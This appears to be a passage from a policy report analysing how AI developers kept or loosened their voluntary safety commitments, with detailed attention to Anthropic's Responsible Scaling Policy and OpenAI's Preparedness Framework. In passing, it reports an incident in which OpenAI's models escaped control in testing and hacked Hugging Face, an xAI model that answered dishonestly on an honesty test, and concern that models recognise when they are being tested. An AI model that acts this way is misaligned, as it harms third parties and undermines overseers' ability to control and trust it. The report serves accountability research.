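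Companies also earned points directly for belonging to the forum, because membership counted as evidence that they shared information about risks. But this affected only two indicators, so it can account for at most 7 points of the 34-percentage-point gap between members and the other ten companies.

### Scores by commitment

| Commitment | Average | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such content with their flagship models and got full marks by default |
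| Public reports on models | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities; five reported tests for severe risks |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Twelve did safety research; two showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | All sixteen joined a forum; two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven documented internal tests of the main risk areas; two covered every risk on the list |
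| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Nine supported relevant research; none met the indicator on public understanding of AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight had a programme that covered AI |
| Security of model weights | 23% | No company with evidence to assess met all three indicators |

The average for model weights depends on the score given to Palantir, which mainly sells software platforms. Wang and colleagues gave it full marks by default in their tables because they did not consider it a frontier developer, but elsewhere they listed it among eleven companies that scored zero. If Palantir scores zero, the average falls to 17%, the figure in their abstract.

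The score for rewards is arguably too low. The companies had promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so Google got half marks for adding generative AI to its existing programme, although the pledge required only one of the two. If either is enough, eight companies kept the promise and the average rises to 50%.

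Some other scores were strict and some were generous, and the effects partly cancel out. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the required risks. Cohere got a point for external red-teaming after taking part in a single public challenge. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The average of 53% therefore only approximates the share of promises that companies kept.

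Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, read the commitments' wording more leniently, judging in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of them, though often weakly. Transformer also reported that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with including them.

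### What companies said when asked

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked AI companies how they were keeping the White House commitments and a separate accord against deceptive AI in elections. Companies had signed the accord in Munich that February. The center later released the companies' emails.

The institute then rated companies only on the elections accord. It accepted their claims "as truthful and honest" without checking them against outside information, according to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The ratings therefore don't show whether companies kept the White House commitments, but the emails are useful because several companies also addressed those commitments in them.

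After the revocation, two companies said that their work followed the commitments. Stability AI replied on 21 January 2025 that it had made "significant progress" in accordance with them. Amazon (2025) wrote a week later that "we continue to invest in AI safety and security in line with those commitments", and gave red-teaming and watermarking as examples. Microsoft's reply of 22 January covered only the elections accord. This probably doesn't reveal much about its position, since the request had gone to an employee who worked on election information.

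Some of the replies suggest that companies were doing more than they had published. Inflection wrote that it encrypted its model weights and let only authorised staff with extra background checks handle them. Wang and colleagues had given it zero for weight security because its public documents described access restrictions only for data and code. If Inflection had published what it told the Brennan Center, it would probably have gained at least one point. Stability AI, which had scored zero for red-teaming, described an internal red-teaming programme it had started in June 2024.

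Other replies interpreted the commitments loosely. Google listed tools it had contributed to a federal research programme and its signature of the Seoul commitments as evidence that it shared information about risks. Neither involves telling a government or a rival about a newly discovered danger. Palantir said it was following "the spirit of these commitments" because building foundation models was not its main business.

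### The commitments since January 2025

In early March 2025 the White House commitments disappeared from the web page where Anthropic tracks its voluntary promises. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the removal was unintentional and not "a change in substance", as People of Color in Tech (2025) reported. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he said. In July 2026 Anthropic still had a page on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. The page's summary was almost the same as in November 2024 and referred to "multiple voluntary frameworks" without naming them.

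Amazon, Stability AI and Anthropic all treated the commitments as still in force after the order was revoked. Such statements are easy to make, but a company could have used the revocation as an excuse to drop the commitments at little risk, because the new president had no interest in enforcing Biden's agreements.

The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered the same issues. A signatory could now argue that California's SB 53 has replaced its commitments on model reports and the security of model weights. It would have a much weaker case for dropping its bounty programme or its research on cancer and climate change, because SB 53 covers neither.

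It is harder to find out whether companies kept doing what they had promised. Wang and colleagues scored only evidence from before the revocation, so their scores cannot show a decline after it. A company that discloses no protection for its model weights in 2026 may have abandoned its safeguards, stopped describing them, or never had any. Measuring a change would require scoring later evidence on the same 30 indicators, but later scorecards, such as the AI Safety Index, use different criteria.

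If the study were repeated, a difference of one or two points in a single company's score could come from the scorers' judgement, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions. It would also be hard to tell how much the commitments themselves had achieved because, as FedScoop pointed out, it was never clear that companies did this work only because of their pledge to the White House.

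Some of the companies' compliance in 2024 depended on the government. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with it because of their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. The ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum got credit for joining a safety forum only because they belonged to the institute's consortium. If Trump had closed the institute, the promises would have remained in place, but the companies would have needed another way to keep them. Keeping the institute open as CAISI therefore helped preserve part of the companies' pledges.

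### Whether cost explains the pattern

Companies did best on promises that took little effort or helped their business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, and every company except Apple listed inappropriate uses. Far fewer could show that they had done work that needs specialists or might produce embarrassing results. Five published the results of adversarial tests, and only Anthropic had a documented programme for detecting insider threats to its models.

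Cost does not fully explain why companies missed commitments. A bounty programme covering AI would be a small expense for IBM or Nvidia, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that either had one. Apple could easily have afforded all eight commitments and still came last. It scored zero even on marking AI-generated content, because it had announced that it would label images but had not yet provided evidence that it did.

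Cost also does not easily explain the complete failure on public understanding of AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had created a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description focused on what AI can do and left out its limitations and wider impact. A less strict test would have produced a better score for the same spending.

Some promises did not suit the companies that made them. The White House asked Palantir and Salesforce for essentially the same things as OpenAI, including protection for model weights, although developing models was not their main business. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to each company's role. Companies also did not have to report their progress, which probably mattered because they could postpone even inexpensive promises without explaining the delay.

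None of the commitments required a company to delay a model, so even a perfect score would not show whether a company would keep a promise to pause.

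## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed

Unlike the White House commitments, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally included a promise to pause. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, keeping the promise in the first four and dropping it in version 3.0. Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since the first version.

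### The pause commitment and its escape clause

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter ones for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, since the models that would need them were still several generations away. If the company could not put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable.

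The commitment always had an exception, but Williams and Freund point out that the original one covered only an "extreme emergency", not ordinary competition. It would have applied, for example, if "a clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

Anthropic widened the clause in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If a rival was about to release a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, with weak filters on dangerous questions, Anthropic would probably still have had to hold back a similar model under version 1.0 until its own safeguards were ready. Under version 2.0 it could release the model without waiting, though it promised to make a significant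 effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

Anthropic made its pause commitment depend partly on competitors three weeks before the presidential election, while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, so the order's later revocation cannot explain the change. The company dropped the commitment sixteen months later.

Version 2.0 also loosened the testing rules by extending the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company disclosed these lapses itself, judged that they posed minimal risk, and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. That argument is plausible, but the episode also shows how easily a company can respond to breaking its own rule by changing it.

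### The security standard of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It could not show that its newest model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards include separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons, and controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

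On 14 May, version 2.2 also narrowed the range of thieves that the security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very skilled employees under a foreign government's control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised, so the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who decided alone to steal the weights.

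Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people using a model without safeguards. It said this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. However, a thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it had to meet it. But the company kept the rest of the standard and later reported that it had put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost.

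### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares three versions: the last one that included a pause commitment, Version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December.

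| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without adequate safeguards | Do not train or deploy it, subject to the escape clause | Delay it in two situations that depend on rivals | Same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at higher levels of capability | Recommended for the industry | Recommended for the industry |
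| AI research threshold | Two: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | One: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Public reports | On capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months | Same, and Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |
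| Outside review of Risk Reports | No Risk Reports | Required for a "highly capable" model if the public report has major redactions | Also required if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |

The two remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has several close competitors and at least one of them lacks strong safeguards.

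Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND, would protect model weights against theft by states. Anthropic had presented it as a future requirement for itself, but version 3.0 lists it only among the industry recommendations. Williams and Freund stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use.

The old AI research threshold had been close to taking effect. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the requirement. But it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6,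 so it had not simply avoided the work.

In return, Anthropic took on new duties to publish information. In each Risk Report, it must assess the dangers of its released models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify those dangers. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk beyond that from rivals' models, it needs approval from both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can choose some of Anthropic's directors. The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other safety work, but it describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

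### Anthropic's three reasons

The first reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but a result of "possibly dangerous" was too weak for that.

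This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade others, but it is a weaker reason for dropping the pause commitment. A company can respond to doubt with caution, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate". The original plan had relied on governments to help with the most demanding safeguards once the dangers became clear. Instead, federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

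Finally, Anthropic argued that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's view that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The example fits imperfectly, because the security standard Anthropic moved to its recommendations was Level 4. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

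In version 3.0 itself, Anthropic put more weight on competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

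### The debate over the rewrite

Many critics objected that Anthropic had benefited from a promise and then withdrawn it. They did not insist that it pause whatever the circumstances. Some said that employees had described the RSP to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, although anyone could read the escape clause. This gives readers less reason to believe the promises in version 3.0.

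Critics also worried that rivals, many of which had modelled their frameworks on the RSP, could cite Anthropic's retreat to justify weakening those frameworks without publishing anything like a Risk Report. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning that could have prompted governments to act. A report that admits high risk while defending the release would not have the same effect.

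Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in its defense that he had never expected the policy to produce a long voluntary pause. He had wanted it to push companies to build safeguards, and to test practices that could later become law. He thought it worked best when a goal was difficult but achievable, as when it led many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on making models harder to jailbreak. But he thought the company could not protect against state-backed thieves in time without slowing down drastically, possibly for years. He also said the prospect of such a pause created pressure to declare models below the thresholds.

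He expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He did not rule out such a pause, but doubted that anyone could specify the right conditions for it in advance. He conceded that the original RSP had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. He answered the complaint that a company can rewrite such a policy at any time by saying that he had first pushed for this change in February 2025, a year before it took effect.

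Karnofsky's case for flexibility is fairly strong if Anthropic's leaders judge the risks well. But the pause commitment appealed to many people because it seemed to limit how much they had to trust that judgement.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They saw three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but noted that the company would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. It could, for instance, have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. They concluded that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic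 carries it out and how other companies react.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has not restored the pause commitment. On 2 April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it could pause even when the policy did not require it to, but acknowledged that this was already true under version 3.0. The wording may make a pause easier to propose inside the company, but a promise to "strongly consider" one is very hard to break, because the company can keep it without pausing.

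Version 3.2, on 29 April, made a more substantial change. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult the Trust about whom to choose. The Trust can now obtain a review before any model crosses the AI research threshold.

In version 3.3 of the policy, on 26 May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The model must now be more capable, able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist, but the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19.

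Anthropic redefined the AI research threshold in version 3.1 and again in version 3.4. In its example of doubling the pace of progress, a year that would normally bring a ninefold improvement from more computing power and better algorithms brings an 81-fold improvement instead, equal to two ordinary years. Anthropic would not count the pace as doubled if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. It reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same rate.

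This definition determines when the two promises to delay apply, and when an outside review can become mandatory even if the Trust doesn't request one. Anthropic could automate much of its research without triggering either.

Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic show unredacted Risk Reports to fewer employees. It must now share them with at least 200, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with few redactions. The company said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important.

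### How well the policy has lasted

The RSP keeps its title and much of its structure, but it no longer contains the text of its central promise, the pause commitment. That commitment lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Executive Order 14110, though its substance began to weaken earlier, when Anthropic widened the escape clause in October 2024. The remaining commitments are to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards, to meet a set of reporting duties, and to delay in fairly unusual circumstances.

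The company's conduct has lasted better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses unreleased models and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its deadline. The system was meant to find at least as much as everyone in the company's bounty programme combined. Anthropic made the comparison itself, so this is better evidence of effort than of how well the safeguards work.

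Anthropic removed its old pause commitment before reaching the levels of capability at which a pause would have meant giving up the most, so the commitment was never tested under those conditions. Nine months later, the company still chose to delay a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

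Anthropic presented the delay as a voluntary precaution, not as a response to an incident. The delay suggests that the company will make some sacrifice for safety without a binding promise, as Karnofsky had argued. But it is weak evidence that the company would accept a much longer delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely.

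Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% after it announced the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Losing its lead would harm Anthropic more than a fall in its share price, but that harm may take longer to appear. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

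## How other developers' safety frameworks changed

Six months after Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies, and its December 2025 edition covered twelve. Seven of the nine companies added had promised a framework at the Seoul summit. The number of frameworks therefore grew after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, even as several leading developers loosened their terms for pausing.

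### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that under that version the company would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI can now release a model with High capability once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

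This change loosened the rule less than it might seem, because OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model could already get a lower score by refusing to answer. OpenAI now calls that method "flawed" and assesses each safeguard separately. It can probably judge the real risk better this way, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether a model has passed.

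The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability, provided that it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
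- keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

If a rival released a model that could help novices make a known pathogen, with filters anyone could get around, OpenAI's clause would let it weaken its own filters as long as they stayed better than the rival's. The clause is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which also applied when a rival was on track to build such a model. But OpenAI's minimum standard still depends on the least careful developer with a comparable model.

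Version 2 also changed the framework's risk categories. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which covers only events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It said it would address political manipulation through its usage rules and monitoring. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and added that output from OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a research subject. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list and made AI self-improvement a separate main category.

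In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman judged the new version "clearly better", partly because it covers the danger from misaligned models inside the company. He still thought it "totally inadequate". OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that a safeguard worked, so he did not consider the document much of a commitment.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on a release. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board can reverse a decision.

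On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. It has no competitor clause. Its threshold for severe harm is close to SB 53's and much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. The latter restores part of the subject OpenAI dropped in 2025, although the company has not defined tiers for it and calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so that framework's competitor clause still applies.

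### Astra and the rule to halt development

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework kept the rule that if a model has Critical capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company first faced this rule in August 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its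 largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring was using roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it rated Astra as its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

OpenAI lost time and money through these delays, so they are better evidence than any wording that the company will sometimes hold back. But they do not clearly show that it followed its own rule. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it had not done so when it rated Astra. Version 2 gives detailed security requirements only for High models. On a strict reading of the rule, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the requirements for Critical models. The company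 could reply that it had specified the new safeguards elsewhere, since the rule does not require them to be in the framework.

The framework was also not the only reason for the two-week pause. The pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI lost control of its models in testing and they hacked Hugging Face, and the company would probably have tightened security anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety. Anthropic said the same month that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

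OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but has apparently not published the new version. The competitor clause of April 2025 therefore remains in the text. The new version will show whether OpenAI keeps the rule to halt development now that the rule applies to one of its models.

It is less clear who at OpenAI does the testing. The first version of the company's framework gave a Preparedness team the job of research, evaluations and forecasts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began evaluating the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company, according to OpenAI's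 *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. By version 3.0, in use in late 2025, these covered misuse, AI research and misaligned models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a review by outside experts for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The reviewers credited the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and praised how it matched levels of security to levels of danger. But they judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions, and they could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

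In the version of its framework that METR quotes, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" could work much like a competitor clause, because a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival has already released one that also enables it. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control and described its threat scenarios in more detail. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had backslid on pausing, did not disclose some thresholds and gave its board no power over releases.

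xAI relies more than the others on numbers, but describes its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize". The reviewers found no one with defined authority over releases and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

METR's comparison shows what each framework contained in December 2025. It includes Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which the *AI Safety Index* does not cover.

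| Developer | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Set times for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | No |

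Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk, from low to critical, and argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is young. Amazon promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Nvidia's framework, unlike the other two, has no capability thresholds. It sets conditions for halting development, but the level of risk depends partly on how customers will use the model and how independently it acts, so an outsider would struggle to predict when Nvidia would stop.

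### Promises missed in practice

The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR's list included ten of the original sixteen. The other six were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, which now calls itself Z.ai. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

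xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, as Gallagher describes, and published a fuller version six months late. The new version barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

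Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing ones applied, then added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later the company published a safety report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model from the start. If so, the public used a new frontier model for a week when only its predecessor's safety report was available.

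A watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of any model with High hacking ability, with no condition about autonomy. But the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, refers to a model that also has "Long-range Autonomy", the condition OpenAI relied on. The watchdog's reading is more natural, but OpenAI's also has some basis in the text. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard.

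Such disputes are hard to settle because no independent body rules on them before a release. Publishing a document late does little harm if the company is already testing its models, but xAI's case is more serious because it released a model well above a clear limit it had set.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 is the broadest outside assessment of these companies. It covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

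| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

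The scores run up to 4.3, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's lower grade may mean little.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But all three wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time, and none offered to pause first.

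The reviewers also found that the same four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The two findings are compatible because SB 53 requires a framework but not a pause commitment. Few thresholds in the fuller frameworks are numerical, and almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use".

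### Objections to the index

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had publicly rejected OpenAI's defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could run careful tests and still lose marks on both, but neither counts towards the safety framework grades.

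The reviewers also decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's average. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and that it may mistake poor disclosure for poor practice.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. The company publishes its models' weights, so its customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, but it does not explain why Mistral has no framework. Mistral promised in Seoul to set a rule about when to publish a model, and such a rule is more useful for open models because a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.

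The finding on pause commitments is the most relevant, and it depends less on the reviewers' opinions because readers can check it against the frameworks. OpenAI's framework does contain a competitor clause. But one reviewer's summary, that developers need not apply their rules strictly when competitors do not, omits the conditions OpenAI places on the clause, and the framework still includes the rule to halt development at the Critical level. The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is less clear. In December 2025, METR still listed conditions for halting both deployment and development in the two companies' frameworks. Either the companies removed or weakened those conditions in the following months, or the reviewers thought the remaining language was too weak to count as a commitment.

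### Terms that became stronger or weaker

| Term | Direction | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Range of dangers covered | Strengthened | Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment; Meta added loss of control; OpenAI covers loss of control in its legal document |
| Rules for models used inside the company | Strengthened | OpenAI and Google DeepMind added them |
| Notice of changes | Strengthened | OpenAI must publish material changes to its legal document within 30 days |
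| Thresholds | Mostly unchanged | Few are numerical; xAI's limit on dishonesty is an exception |
| Final say over releases | Mostly unchanged | OpenAI's chief executive decides; authority remains unclear at Google DeepMind and xAI |
| OpenAI's halt at the Critical level | Unchanged in the text | OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued the rest |
| Pause commitments at Google DeepMind and Meta | Weakened | According to the index's reviewers |
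| Safeguards regardless of what rivals do | Weakened | OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025 |
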